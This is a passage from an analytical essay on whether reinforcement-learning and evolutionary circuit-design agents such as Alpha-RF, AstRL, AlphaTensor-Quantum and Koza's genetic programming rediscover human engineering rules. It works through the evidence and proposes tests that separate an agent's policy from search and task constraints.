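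The specification sets no limit on ripple, so any value of r is an assumption. The table gives n from the formula for three values of r, followed by the whole number of resonators a designer would need.

| Ripple | −15 dB target | −20 dB target | −30 dB target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 dB | 3.94, so 4 | 4.48, so 5 | 5.54, so 6 |
| 1 dB | 2.83, so 3 | 3.37, so 4 | 4.43, so 5 |
| 3 dB | 2.21, so 3 | 2.75, so 3 | 3.81, so 4 |
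| Alpha-RF's best design | 2 | 4 | not stated in the text |

(The targets below the band were 5 dB looser and never require more resonators than those above it.)

With 1 dB of ripple, the formula gives 3, 4 and 5, compared with Alpha-RF's 2 and 4. The direction and one of Alpha-RF's two numbers match, but the size of the step does not. At this distance from the band, each additional resonator adds about 9.4 dB of attenuation, so tightening the target by 5 dB requires roughly half a resonator more. After rounding, that means one more or none, whereas Alpha-RF's design gained two.

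The two-resonator design is the exception, because it missed its −15 dB target if the real filter behaved at all like the ideal one. An ideal two-resonator Chebyshev filter with 1 dB of ripple reaches only about −8 dB at the test frequency. Measuring the bandwidth between the half-power points, as engineers often do, brings this to between −11 and −12 dB. Even with 3 dB of ripple, the filter reaches only about −13 dB.

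It could still have been the best-scoring candidate. A filter that reaches −11.5 dB when the request is −15 dB loses only 0.023 of reward. A third resonator would recover that, but it would also absorb some of the signal. If it lowered the peak transmission from −1 dB to −1.13 dB, the reward would fall by the same 0.023, cancelling the gain. With differences this small, designs with two, three and four resonators may have had nearly equal scores, and the winner among 10,000 random candidates may have depended on luck or on small errors in the neural simulator.

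We can't tell from the comparison which of these happened. The Chebyshev formula assumes lossless resonators and coupling that is constant across frequencies, and real channels have neither. The text also doesn't include the two-resonator filter's measured rejection, which would show directly whether the filter met the target.

The calculation shows that a strict rejection target sets a minimum number of resonators but no maximum. A filter with seven resonators could meet all three targets, so an agent that always used seven would satisfy them without following any rule about when to add more. The reward penalises the loss that extra resonators add, which favours using no more than necessary but doesn't require it.

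If Alpha-RF rediscovered any design rule, it was therefore most likely the economical use of resonators. The evidence would be a resonator count that stays near the minimum across many specifications, even when larger counts would also have met them. Two data points, one of which is probably below the minimum, do not show this pattern.

### When the developers supply the rule

*AstRL* (Guo, Ho and colleagues, 2026) is an easy and useful case for the definition because the team measured how much a supplied rule helped. They trained a reinforcement learning agent to design three kinds of analog circuit at the transistor level: an oscillator, a comparator (which decides which of two voltages is higher) and an amplifier. The agent starts from a fragment of three to seven transistors and adds one connection at a time.

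Many analog circuits consist of two mirrored halves that process the difference between two signals. To preserve this structure, the agent can choose a *symmetric modifier* when it connects a component in the left half, and the program then makes the matching connection in the right half. A mask also prevents structurally invalid connections, such as a short circuit between two wires, by setting their probability to zero.

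Expert knowledge also enters in other ways. Before the main training, the agent learned to imitate the construction of 1,172 existing circuits. During training it kept imitating a small set of expert designs, with gradually decreasing weight. A second network, trained to distinguish expert fragments from the agent's early attempts, added a small reward when a partial circuit resembled an expert's and a small penalty when it did not.

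Guo and colleagues then removed these components one at a time and counted the designs that met the full specification.

| Version | Oscillator (%) | Comparator (%) | Amplifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete | 13.6 | 99.2 | 65.2 |
| without the expert-similarity reward | 0 | 6.1 | 82.8 |
| without imitation | 0 | 0 | 68.2 |
| without masks | 0 | 33.1 | 0 |
| without symmetric modifiers | not applicable | not tested | 0 |

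The last row does not prove that amplifiers need symmetry. Without the modifiers, none of the amplifiers met the specification, but 98% still worked in simulation. The agent also had a harder task, because it had to build each half separately and get many more steps right in a row. Only 6.1% of its amplifiers were new, meaning absent from the dataset, compared with 100% with the modifiers. The team says the modifiers keep the search manageable and stop it from settling on poor solutions. That explanation concerns how hard it is to find symmetric amplifiers one connection at a time, so good asymmetric ones could still exist.

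The amplifier's specification also favours symmetry, because one target is a gain difference of less than 2 dB between the two sides, which a mirrored circuit meets almost automatically. This target would have given even an agent without symmetric modifiers or expert examples a strong incentive to build matching halves.

Symmetry in a mirrored AstRL amplifier does not show that the agent discovered symmetry, because the developers put it there. Guo and colleagues present the modifiers as built-in assumptions. They want the designs to follow standard conventions because they think the lack of such guidance held back the adoption of earlier automatic design methods. The comparator did well without the modifiers, but the agent had an expert comparator to imitate, so symmetry in those designs would not count as a discovery either.

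In the amplifier column, removing the expert-similarity reward unexpectedly raised the success rate from 65.2% to 82.8%, and removing imitation left it about the same. Pushing the agent to resemble experts apparently did not help it meet the specification for this circuit. The other two circuits showed the opposite, and the team reports no repeat runs in this comparison, so the difference may not be stable.

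### When separate agents find the same layout

An agent that never sees a human design is a better candidate for rediscovery. In *Automated Atomic Silicon Quantum Dot Circuit Design via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lupoiu, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained such an agent to design logic gates out of single atomic sites. Removing a hydrogen atom from a specially prepared silicon surface leaves a site, or *dot*, that can hold an electric charge. Charges on neighbouring dots repel each other and settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy. If the dots are in the right places, that arrangement computes a logical function of the inputs.

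The agent begins with an empty area between the input and output wires and adds one dot at a time. It earns 0.4 divided by the number of rows in the gate's truth table each time a dot makes another row correct, and loses the same amount each time a dot makes a correct row wrong. It also receives a small penalty for every dot. It earns 1.0 for a working layout it has not found before. It gets no reward for symmetry or for resembling human designs.

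Lupoiu and colleagues trained five agents to design an AND gate, each from a different random seed. Before training, the five had different and widely spread probabilities for where to put the first dot. After 1,000 rounds of design and training, four had the same distribution, and the fifth had a different one but the same design policy. All five learned to place two dots symmetrically about the centre line, close to the input wires, as human designers had done in earlier publications.

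This is better evidence than Alpha-RF's because the repeated runs make an accident unlikely and the team looked at the agent's choice probabilities, not only at the winning designs. The symmetric pair is therefore part of the agent's policy, however it arose.

Its origin is harder to establish. An AND gate gives the same answer when its two inputs are swapped, so if the input wires mirror each other, the mirror image of any working layout also works. A symmetric layout is therefore a natural solution, but not necessarily the only one. Some asymmetric layouts may work just as well, each with a mirrored twin. Or the physics may rule out nearly everything except a symmetric pair near the inputs, in which case the five agents would agree because almost nothing else works. Agreement between seeds is most expected when the rule is forced, so it is not evidence that the agents had a choice. All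 five also shared a network design, a training algorithm and a reward, any of which could have pushed them towards the same layout.

The team compared their agent's rewards with those of a policy that places dots uniformly at random. The same policy could help show whether the symmetric pair is forced or preferred. If it found enough working AND gates, the team could count how many contain the pair. If nearly all of them did, the pair would be forced. If few did, the five agents would share a real preference for it, possibly because the per-dot penalty favours compact layouts.

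An engineering rule guides choices across a range of requirements, but the comparison of seeds covers only one gate. It does not show whether "put a symmetric pair near the inputs" also guides the agent on other gates, particularly those whose inputs are not interchangeable.

### Evolved circuits and old patents

The best-documented matches between automatic designs and human ones come from genetic programming, which is not reinforcement learning. Genetic programming keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one, and produces the next generation by recombining and mutating the better ones. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, by Koza, Bennett and colleagues, each program is a set of instructions for growing a circuit from an *embryo*, a minimal circuit with a signal source, two fixed resistors and one or more modifiable wires. The instructions insert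 components or change connections, for example by duplicating a part in series or in parallel.

*Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) describes a run that designed a low-pass filter from inductors and capacitors. The filter had to pass frequencies below 1,000 Hz and suppress those above 2,000 Hz. The best circuit in the first, random generation had a single capacitor between the signal path and ground. The best circuit of the run was a ladder with seven rungs, each with an inductor in line with the signal and a capacitor to ground. This circuit infringes a patent that George Campbell of American Telephone and Telegraph obtained in 1917.

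The runs received no filter theory and no rules of thumb about rungs, but they could use only inductors and capacitors, and they had steps for series and parallel duplication that make repeated structures easy to grow. Those limits nearly force the rule "inductors in line, capacitors to ground", and Koza observes that a working filter with two of each would probably have to use them that way. The task did not require Campbell's repeated ladder, since other runs on low-pass filters produced structures that Otto Zobel patented in 1925 and Wilhelm Cauer in the 1930s.

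Koza also reports how often an evolved design matches a patented one when the goal is only to duplicate the invention's function. His group took six analog circuits patented in 2000 and 2001 and six lens systems patented between 1940 and 2000, and evolved a design with the same function as each. Only one evolved design in each group of six infringed the patent. Some of the others used the invention's principle in a structure the patent did not cover, and the rest solved the problem in an unrelated way. Koza's explanation is that a specification usually has many solutions, and evolutionary search is not biased toward the one a human thought of.

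This is very direct evidence that there was room for other designs. It also gives a rough idea of how surprising a match should be, but infringement is a strict legal test, so designs that reused a principle without infringing count as misses. A looser standard, closer to "follows the same engineering rule", would produce more than one match in six.

Koza's evolutionary runs produced circuits, but no agent whose choices could depend on the rule. A run leaves no policy that can take a new specification and respond with more or fewer rungs, so a stricter filter would require a new run starting from random recipes. If that run also ended in a ladder, the search would have found the ladder twice without retaining anything from the first run. It seems fair to say that the runs rediscovered Campbell's circuit, but too strong to say that they rediscovered the rule for when and how to use it.

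### Is finding a forced rule an achievement?

A defender of Alpha-RF could object that a rule should count as rediscovered even if physics forces it. Physics forces resonators to be shorter at higher frequencies, but a designer still has to discover this. The agent began with random outputs and a score, and ended with designs that follow the relation. A student who worked out the same relation from many simulations would deserve credit, even though Maxwell's equations allow no alternative. Many of the rules engineers are proudest of are also at least partly forced, so a definition that excludes forced rules might exclude much of what engineers know.

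The objection is right that finding a working design is an achievement. Random guessing fails at most tasks of this kind because several parts must be in the right places with the right values at the same time. In Koza's runs, the first random generation rarely contained anything with more than a few useful parts.

The agent's achievement is solving the task, and an agent that solves it will necessarily follow any rule that every solution must follow. Once a team has shown that its agent meets specifications at 30 and 35 GHz, the shorter resonator at 35 GHz is not an additional finding, and reporting it as a discovered intuition counts the same success twice. A student gets credit for more than producing good filters, because a student can usually also state the relation, apply it to a channel of a different width and say when it fails. Claiming that an agent has these abilities requires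 separate evidence.

A rule that the template forces can still be evidence of what an agent learned, if the agent gets only one attempt. Suppose the policy outputs a single layout for each specification, and the layouts meet their targets across the whole frequency range. The relation between frequency and length must then be in the policy's mapping from input to output, since no later selection among candidates could have produced it. It would be accurate to say that the agent learned the length rule, but "rediscovered" would still wrongly imply that the template offered an alternative. Alpha-RF's architecture would allow this test if the team left out the test-time sampling.

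## Finding rules in the designs an agent produces

Anyone who has an agent's designs can check whether the designs follow a rule, even without access to the agent. Tran and colleagues started with two rules that engineers already knew and looked for them in a handful of filters. Other researchers start with the designs and look for what they have in common, which can reveal rules that nobody had written down. Some of these methods are older than circuit-designing agents and work on the output of any design program, whether or not it learns.

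### Relations shared by the best designs

In *Innovization*, Deb and Srinivasan (2006) proposed such a method for mechanical design. It needs at least two conflicting goals, such as making a motor small and making it powerful. Optimising for one goal gives a single best design, which can't show a pattern. Optimising for conflicting goals gives a range of *Pareto-optimal* designs, which can't be made better on one goal without becoming worse on another. The method finds these with an evolutionary algorithm, refines a sample of them, checks them with a second optimisation technique, and then looks for relations among their dimensions. Deb and Srinivasan did the last step mostly by inspecting plots of the values.

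One of their examples is a coil spring that should use little material and develop little stress. The designer chooses the wire diameter d, the coil diameter D and the number of turns N. The spring's stiffness is

k = G d⁴ / (8 N D³),

where G depends on the material. The optimal springs varied widely. The smallest had 9 turns of 0.283-inch wire, while the least stressed had 21 turns of 0.5-inch wire and about ten times the volume. Yet all of them had a stiffness of 560 pounds per inch.

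That number comes from a requirement that the spring give by at least 1.25 inches as the load rises from 300 to 1,000 pounds, which means its stiffness can be at most 700/1.25 = 560. When Deb and Srinivasan doubled the required movement, the optimal springs all had a stiffness of about 280, and when they halved it, about 1,120.

The formulas also explain why the best springs are as stiff as the requirement allows. Stress does not depend on the number of turns, so a designer can save material by removing turns until the spring reaches the stiffness limit. The rule is to use as few turns as possible, which is similar to the sparing use of resonators in a filter.

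Some of the other relations they found mainly reflect the limits of the search. For a disc brake that had to be light and stop quickly, every optimal design had discs 1.5 mm thick and an actuating force of 1,000 newtons, the thinnest discs and largest force the set-up allowed. These values are useful to someone building brakes under the same limits, but different limits would give different values.

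### Checking the rule against worse designs

A relation shared by good designs is only informative if worse designs tend to lack it. The spring rule passes this test. Adding a tenth turn to the smallest spring breaks the rule by lowering the stiffness to 504. The spring still meets every requirement and has the same stress, but it uses 9% more material.

*Discovering Design Principles for Soft Multi-objective Decision Making* (Bandaru, Bittermann and Deb, 2011) defines a design principle as a relation that holds for all or most Pareto-optimal designs and for no others. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a spring can have the ideal stiffness and still be worse than one made of a different wire. It is more practical to look for a relation that is common among the best designs and uncommon among the rest.

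Their motor example fits this version well. The motor had to be cheap and deliver high torque, and the search could choose between 10 and 80 turns per coil, three types of metal lamination, two ways of connecting the coils and 16 wire gauges. All the optimal motors had 18 turns per coil and the same lamination type, connection and gauge. They differed only in the number of laminations, which ranged from 28 to 172.

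Bandaru and colleagues also automated the search for relations. Their program raises each quantity in a list to some power and multiplies the results, then adjusts the powers until the product is nearly the same for as many optimal designs as possible. However, it computes its score from the optimal designs alone. Given the stiffness (k), wire diameter (d), coil diameter (D) and number of turns (N) of each spring, it could report that k N D³ / d⁴ is constant and give this relation a perfect score. This is the formula for stiffness, so it holds for every spring made from the same material. A comparison with worse springs would show that the relation is not specific to optimal designs.

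The worse designs may also be worth studying for their own sake. In multi-objective optimisation, a design is *dominated* if another is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. *Discovering Design Principles From Dominated Solutions* (2013) proposed looking for principles in dominated designs, whereas earlier work had concentrated on non-dominated ones.

Even a correct analysis is limited by the quality of the optimiser that supplied the designs. Deb and Srinivasan found that the optimal springs used 5 of the 42 available wire diameters. For what appears to be the same problem, Bandaru and colleagues found 7, the original five plus two sizes in between. The first search had probably missed some optimal springs, so the rule "use only these five wires" was partly a result of how that search was done.

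Alpha-RF's length rule fails the contrast test because a plot of length against achieved centre frequency would show nearly the same curve for good filters as for those with poor rejection or high loss. Plotting length against the *requested* frequency would separate them, but only because a filter with the wrong length misses that frequency.

Tran and colleagues could run this comparison on the layouts they had already simulated for training, many of which are presumably poor filters. They could also use these layouts to test whether the agent is economical with resonators, by counting the resonators in every layout that meets a given specification. If those layouts had four to seven resonators while the agent's designs nearly always had four, economy would be a real feature of its designs.

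### Sequences of steps that recur

Innovization compares dimensions, so it suits agents that size a fixed template. When an agent builds a circuit one step at a time, the order of its steps is also evidence. In *Automated Gadget Discovery in Science*, Trenkwalder, López Incera and colleagues (2022) developed a method for finding *gadgets*, short sequences of steps that recur in an agent's successful designs. The method would suit AstRL but not Alpha-RF, which takes only one step.

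The method scores a candidate gadget on two quantities. Its *support* is the fraction of successful designs that contain its steps in the right order, with or without other steps in between. Its *cohesion* measures how close together the steps are:

cohesion = number of steps in the gadget / average length of the shortest stretch that contains them.

The final score, which Trenkwalder and colleagues call interestingness, is support times cohesion.

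Suppose an agent that arranges optical parts has produced four designs:

1. mirror, splitter, prism, hologram
2. mirror, prism, splitter, hologram
3. prism, mirror, hologram, splitter
4. prism, hologram, splitter, mirror

The candidate gadget is "mirror, then splitter". The first three designs contain it and the fourth has them in the wrong order, so the support is 3/4. The shortest stretches are 2, 3 and 3 steps long, an average of 8/3, so the cohesion is 2 / (8/3) = 0.75. The score is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56.

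The team first tried this on simulated optics experiments. The agent placed beam splitters, mirrors, prisms and holograms in the paths of four photons. It earned a reward if three of them ended up *entangled*, meaning their measured properties were correlated in a way classical physics cannot explain. Ten agents each produced 10,000 different successful set-ups of 12 elements. The team kept only gadgets of four to six steps that earned the reward on their own.

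This left 44 gadgets. Among them were two equivalent forms of the Mach-Zehnder interferometer, a standard device that splits a beam into two paths and recombines it. The automatic method thus recovered the same devices that experts had found by studying an earlier agent's designs by hand. Six gadgets had exactly the same parts as these interferometers (one mirror, one prism and two beam splitters), and they came from five of the ten agents.

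The agreement between separate agents is better evidence than the support values, which probably reflect a search setting more than the gadgets themselves. All 44 gadgets have a support between 0.086 and 0.1001, so each appears in roughly 1,000 of an agent's 10,000 designs. The agents used tree search, which records the moves tried so far and favours branches that have led to new successes. To stop an agent from working on one branch for too long, the team added a "boredom" threshold, after which the search reset. This threshold was also 1,000.

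The cohesion values suggest the same conclusion. Dividing the number of steps in a gadget by its cohesion gives the average length of the stretch it occupies, and for nearly all the gadgets this is very close to a whole number. For example, one four-step gadget has a cohesion of 0.6658, which gives 6.01. We would expect whole numbers if the 1,000 or so designs that contain a gadget all begin the same way and differ only in what follows. In that case, the agent found the gadget once and then produced about 1,000 variations on it.

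Frequent steps may also do nothing. One interferometer gadget has a support of 0.1001. The same gadget followed by a hologram has a support of 0.0991 and produces the same class of entangled state. The scores barely indicate that the hologram is unnecessary, because the method only examines successful designs. A direct test would be to remove one step at a time from a gadget and check whether the design is still rewarded.

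### The situations in which a gadget appears

The team's second study shows that researchers can learn much more from a gadget when they also analyse the situation in which the agent used it. The task was to protect information in a circuit of four *qubits*, the quantum counterparts of bits. The information starts in the first qubit, and measuring that qubit can destroy the information. The program places three of each circuit's nine operations at random, and the agent, this time a neural network, fills in the other six. Three agents each produced 80,000 different circuits in which the information survived.

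Ranking the 29 resulting gadgets by frequency and compactness is not very informative. The top gadget consists of two single-qubit gates on the second qubit. The two most interesting gadgets have the lowest scores, 0.145 and 0.128, and a stricter cut-off would have removed them. Each entangles the first two qubits with a gate, then jointly measures the first qubit and another one. These are *teleportation* gadgets, which move the information from the first qubit to another.

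Trenkwalder and colleagues then grouped gadgets that the agent used in similar contexts, where a context is the unfinished circuit the agent observed just before using the gadget. They collected 2,000 contexts for each gadget. The teleportation gadgets formed a separate group because most of their contexts had a measurement, placed by the program, on the first qubit, so the information would have been lost.

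The rewards show how strong this pattern is. A circuit's reward is +1 if the information has survived so far and −1 if it hasn't. For the five gadgets in the teleportation group, the circuits that came before them had average rewards between −0.64 and −0.76, so the information was already lost in 82% to 88% of those circuits. For gadgets in another group, the average was 0.98 or 0.99, so hardly any of the circuits needed repair. In examples the team checked, the reward changed from negative to positive after the agent added a teleportation gadget.

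The context in which an agent takes a step is more informative than how often it takes it, because an engineering rule connects a requirement with a choice. For example, "This agent entangles the first two qubits when a measurement could disturb the first" has the form of a rule and suggests what the step is for, whereas "This agent often entangles the first two qubits" describes only a habit.

However, to tell whether the agent follows the rule, we need to know how often it used teleportation when there was a threat, and the data only show how often there was a threat when it used teleportation. An agent that used teleportation in response to one threat in ten, and never otherwise, would give the same result. All five gadgets in the group came from two of the three agents. The third may have dealt with threats in another way, or may have used teleportation too rarely for the method to list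 it.

Leaving out failed circuits also makes it harder to identify the agent's preferences. If a circuit works despite a measurement that would otherwise have destroyed the information, something in the circuit must have protected that information. Every successful circuit with such a measurement must therefore include protection, and only the choice of teleportation over other forms of protection could reflect the agent's own preference.

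### Giving the gadgets back to the agent

Another way to test whether a gadget matters is to let an agent use it as a single move. If the gadget is a useful building block, the agent should learn faster.

Olle, Yevtushenko and Marquardt (2025) tried this on quantum error correction in *Scaling the Automated Discovery of Quantum Circuits via Reinforcement Learning with Gadgets*. Quantum error correction spreads the information of one or more *logical* qubits over many physical qubits so that errors can be detected and repaired. Their agents designed *encoders*, the circuits that spread the information. The main building block is the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1. The task gets harder as the code's *distance* increases. A code of distance 5 can detect any error that affects up to four qubits.

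The team collected about 100 encoders for small codes, removed duplicates, relabelled the qubits so that similar circuits looked similar, and searched for repeated patterns by eye. The first pattern they found was a pair of CNOTs. They gave this pair to new agents as a single move and noticed a larger pattern, made of four pairs, in those agents' circuits. The team then guessed how the series would continue and built blocks for 8, 16 and 32 qubits. These larger blocks were the most powerful in the experiments, but the agents had not produced them.

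For a code with 21 physical qubits, one logical qubit and distance 5, agents needed about 6,000 rounds of training with CNOTs alone, but 300 when they also had the 16-qubit block. For a code with 31 physical and seven logical qubits, also of distance 5, learning was 50 times faster, and the share of agents that succeeded rose from about 10% to 100%. The team reached distance 7 with the larger blocks, but never found a code of distance 6 or more with CNOTs alone.

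A code detects errors with a set of checks, each involving several qubits, and checks on fewer qubits are generally preferable. In the 21-qubit code, however, agents with the 16-qubit block produced checks that were on average 50% larger than those of agents with CNOTs alone. The new moves therefore changed which designs the agents found, as well as how quickly they found them.

People searching by eye had also missed some patterns. Yevtushenko and Marquardt (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Gadgets in Quantum Circuits for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a program that converts each circuit into a graph and looks for repeated pieces. It found two new families of gadgets in encoders for small codes. In its simplest form, the program accepts any suitable piece that occurs more than once in the whole collection. Some pieces would meet this criterion by chance, since there are 4,845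 ways to pick four CNOTs from a circuit of 20.

Yevtushenko and Marquardt therefore tested one of the new gadgets, which contains four CNOTs, against an older one with eight. On a code with 29 physical qubits and distance 6, agents with CNOTs alone failed, but agents with either gadget succeeded. They were two to six times faster with the older gadget, while the new one gave circuits with fewer CNOTs. The researchers attribute both differences to the number of CNOTs in each gadget.

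If they are right, part of the benefit may come from the size of the gadgets rather than their particular pattern. Any block of eight gates shortens the sequence of moves an agent has to learn, and shorter sequences are easier to learn. Neither paper compares its gadgets with arbitrary blocks of the same size. If arbitrary blocks helped just as much, the experiments would show that larger moves are useful, but not that the agents had found good ones. Neither team tried to match its gadgets with rules that human designers follow, so the results don't show whether the gadgets are expert-like.

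### Comparing circuits with known constructions

When a task has an exact mathematical description, researchers can prove that an agent's circuit does the same job as a known construction. Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor*, did this with AlphaTensor-Quantum, an agent from Google DeepMind and the quantum computing company Quantinuum. Its task is to rewrite a given quantum circuit with fewer *T gates*. On a quantum computer that corrects its own errors, T gates require far more resources than Clifford gates, such as the CNOT.

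The agent does not work on the circuit directly. A program first converts the expensive part of the circuit into a three-dimensional table of zeros and ones, called the signature tensor 𝒯. Each T gate corresponds to a list u of zeros and ones, with one entry per qubit, and a circuit with R such gates has the tensor

𝒯 = u₁⊗u₁⊗u₁ + … + u_R⊗u_R⊗u_R,

where u⊗u⊗u is the table whose entry at position (i, j, k) is the product of the i-th, j-th and k-th entries of u, and 1 + 1 counts as 0. In each move, the agent picks a list u and the program subtracts its table from what is left of 𝒯. The game ends when only zeros remain, and every move costs one point, so the agent tries to finish in as few moves as possible.

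Two circuits made of CNOT and T gates have the same tensor exactly when they perform the same operation, apart from Clifford gates. Every finished game therefore gives a correct circuit, which is a much stronger guarantee than a neural simulator's estimate.

The best-known result concerns multiplication in finite fields, a kind of arithmetic on strings of m bits that is common in cryptography. The schoolbook method multiplies every bit of one string by every bit of the other, which takes m² products. In 1962 terms and today, a faster route is Karatsuba's method, which starts from

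(a₁x + a₀)(b₁x + b₀) = a₁b₁x² + (a₁b₀ + a₀b₁)x + a₀b₀.

The right-hand side contains four products. But the middle bracket equals (a₁ + a₀)(b₁ + b₀) − a₁b₁ − a₀b₀, and the last two terms are already known, so three products are enough. Splitting the halves again in the same way reduces the total from m² to about m^1.58, where 1.58 is log₂ 3.

In a quantum circuit, each product of two bits takes a *Toffoli gate*, which flips one qubit if two others are both 1. Ruiz and colleagues gave the agent schoolbook circuits and counted the Toffoli gates in the circuits it produced from them. The last row of the table is computed from Karatsuba's formula.

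| Bits (m) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook circuit | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 36 | 49 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| AlphaTensor-Quantum | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 18 | 22 | 29 | 35 | 46 |
| m^1.58 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 17.1 | 21.9 | 27.0 | 32.5 | 38.5 |

Up to seven bits, the agent's counts follow Karatsuba's formula almost exactly. After that they rise above it, and from 2 to 10 bits they grow roughly as m^1.70. Ruiz and colleagues describe the result as an algorithm with the same complexity as Karatsuba's, but the agent produced nine circuits, and the general algorithm is an extrapolation from their sizes. Equal counts also don't show that the circuits split their inputs in half as Karatsuba's method does. Showing that would require tracing which sums each circuit multiplies.

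For two to five bits, the counts equal the best known lower bound for non-quantum circuits, so they are probably optimal. If so, any good enough optimiser would reach the same numbers. But the task was still hard. Even without special treatment of Toffoli gates, the agent's ten-bit multiplier needed 196 T gates, compared with 350 for the best earlier method.

The agent also matched human designers on addition. It started from adders that use about 2n Toffoli gates for n-bit numbers and cut this to about n. Human designers had needed more than a decade to make the same improvement, using a technique that inserts measurements into the circuit. The agent's developers did not give it this technique, but they supplied some of what it needed. The reward deducted only two points for seven moves that together form a Toffoli gate, and a preparatory step had added spare qubits. Ruiz and colleagues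 attribute the saving to these spare qubits, which let Toffoli gates move along the circuit until they can be combined.

### Policy, search or task

A pattern in an agent's designs may come from its policy, from a search that selected among candidates, or from a task that allowed few other solutions. The designs look the same in each case. For example, AlphaTensor-Quantum finds circuits using a tree search guided by a neural network, and a finished multiplier circuit doesn't show how much the network contributed.

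Researchers can narrow down the explanations by producing designs in other ways and analysing them in the same way. Successful random designs would show the influence of the task, as with the AND gates of Lupoiu and colleagues. In the four-qubit study, researchers could fill the six free places at random and count how often the successful circuits use teleportation. If they used it about as often as the agents' circuits, the task would be enough to explain the pattern.

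One can test the influence of the search by changing its settings. If the optics team halved the boredom threshold to 500 and the support of the gadgets fell from about 0.1 to about 0.05, that would show that support had been a measure of the threshold. The corresponding test for AlphaTensor-Quantum would be to run the network without the tree search.

A pattern much more common in the agent's designs than in random successes could still come from the reward. The economical use of resonators is a likely example because Alpha-RF's reward favours it. An evolutionary algorithm with the same reward might well produce equally economical filters. Deb and Srinivasan would welcome that result, since they want rules that hold for good designs regardless of which program finds them. But evidence of what an agent has learned would then have to come from its choices, not its finished filters.

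## Finding rules in how the agent responds to new specifications

A filter engineer who knows the resonator rule adds resonators when a customer asks for stronger rejection and removes some when the customer accepts weaker rejection. An agent may respond the same way. Researchers can check for this by changing the specification and recording what the policy proposes before any search or selection affects the result.

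### Changing one target at a time

Suppose the rule in question is "stricter rejection, more resonators". A response test could go like this:

1. Choose a starting specification that some filter can meet, and write down what the rule predicts.
2. Tighten the rejection target in small steps and leave the other targets alone.
3. At each step, record the policy's raw output. For Alpha-RF this means the six probabilities for the number of resonators, plus the centre and spread of each of the other nine dimensions.
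4. Repeat from many other starting specifications.
5. Repeat everything with several agents trained from different random seeds.

Using the raw output excludes luck from sampling and help from the neural simulator. Different starting points are needed because the response may depend on the other targets. An agent might, like a sensible engineer, add resonators when the loss limit is loose but not when it is strict, and one starting point would show only half of this. Comparing agents trained with different seeds helps distinguish a property of one network from an effect of the training method. If training left the direction of the response to chance, five agents would all respond in the predicted direction only once in 32 times.

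Changing only one target at a time can be difficult. Alpha-RF's bandwidth target is a fraction of the centre frequency, so raising the centre frequency from 30 GHz to 35 GHz widens a 7% band from 2.1 GHz to 2.45 GHz. In their rejection test, Tran and colleagues changed the targets above and below the band together, so the result can't be attributed to either one alone.

A step-by-step agent also observes the current state of the circuit, so testing it requires giving it the same half-finished circuit with different targets and comparing its next moves.

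Some agents cannot be tested this way because they do not take the specification as input. *Inverse Design in Distributed Circuits Using Single-Step Reinforcement Learning* trains its policy network for one target response and gives it the same constant input every time, so each new target requires a new training run. Comparing networks trained for different targets would only show how the training method responds to a specification.

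### Measuring how selective the response is

Tran and colleagues' claim that their agent can "selectively target" key parameters needs a measure of how much each parameter moves. Millimetres and gigahertz are not comparable, so it helps to express every change as a fraction of the range the developers allowed:

sensitivity = (change in parameter / range of parameter) / (change in target / range of target).

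A parameter's share of the response is the absolute value of its sensitivity divided by the sum of the absolute sensitivities of all parameters.

In an example with invented numbers, two agents receive a request for a four-resonator filter, and the requested centre frequency then rises by 2.2 GHz, a fifth of Alpha-RF's 11 GHz range. Both agents keep four resonators and shorten them by 0.40 mm, a quarter of the allowed range of 1.6 mm. They differ in what they do to the five openings, whose widths have a range of 1.4 mm.

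| | Change in length | Change in each opening | Sensitivity of length | Sensitivity of each opening | Share of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | −0.40 mm | 0.028 mm | −1.25 | 0.10 | 71% |
| Agent B | −0.40 mm | 0.21 mm | −1.25 | 0.75 | 25% |

Agent A mainly adjusts the length, while agent B adjusts everything. A plot of length against frequency would be identical for the two.

A large share doesn't necessarily match what an expert would do. How strongly an opening couples two resonators depends on its width relative to the wavelength, so an engineer who moves a filter to a higher frequency and wants the same relative bandwidth will probably adjust the openings as well. The best test is to compare the agent's shares with those in filters that engineers design for the same two specifications. The shares also depend on the ranges the developers allowed, because the same change in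 an opening, in millimetres, counts for less if the range is wider. A shift in the centre of a distribution means little if the distribution is much wider than the shift, so the results should include the spreads too.

### Intuition or search

The psychology paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) adopts Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation brings up information from memory, and that information contains the answer. In a design agent, the specification would be the cue, and the trained weights would serve as the memory.

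Simon's definition of intuition allows for checking. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders of firefighting companies usually thought of only one option, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. The commanders imagined how that option would play out, and changed it or moved on to the next if they saw a problem. A designer who simulates a first idea before building it does much the same. The designer's intuition shows in how good the first idea is. We can learn little from Alpha-RF's published designs about how good its first ideas are, because each published design is the best of 10,000.

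Kahneman was impressed by experts' errors and Klein by their successes, but they agreed that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and enough practice to learn them. Alpha-RF's training meets both conditions for many specifications, since the neural simulator always gives the same response for the same layout and training takes millions of steps. But for the strictest rejection targets, the simulator's errors can exceed the signal, so the feedback is unreliable.

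Kahneman and Klein also discuss "wicked" environments, in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. An early 20th-century physician had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. Similarly, if an agent's reward includes a neural simulator's errors, training could reinforce choices that would not work in a real filter. Kahneman and Klein add that people's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Likewise, a policy that puts 99% of its probability on four resonators may have settled on a bad habit.

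Sampling can hide a policy with very little intuition. If one draw from the policy gives a satisfactory design with probability p, then K independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance that one draw succeeds | K = 1 | K = 100 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 3% | 95% |
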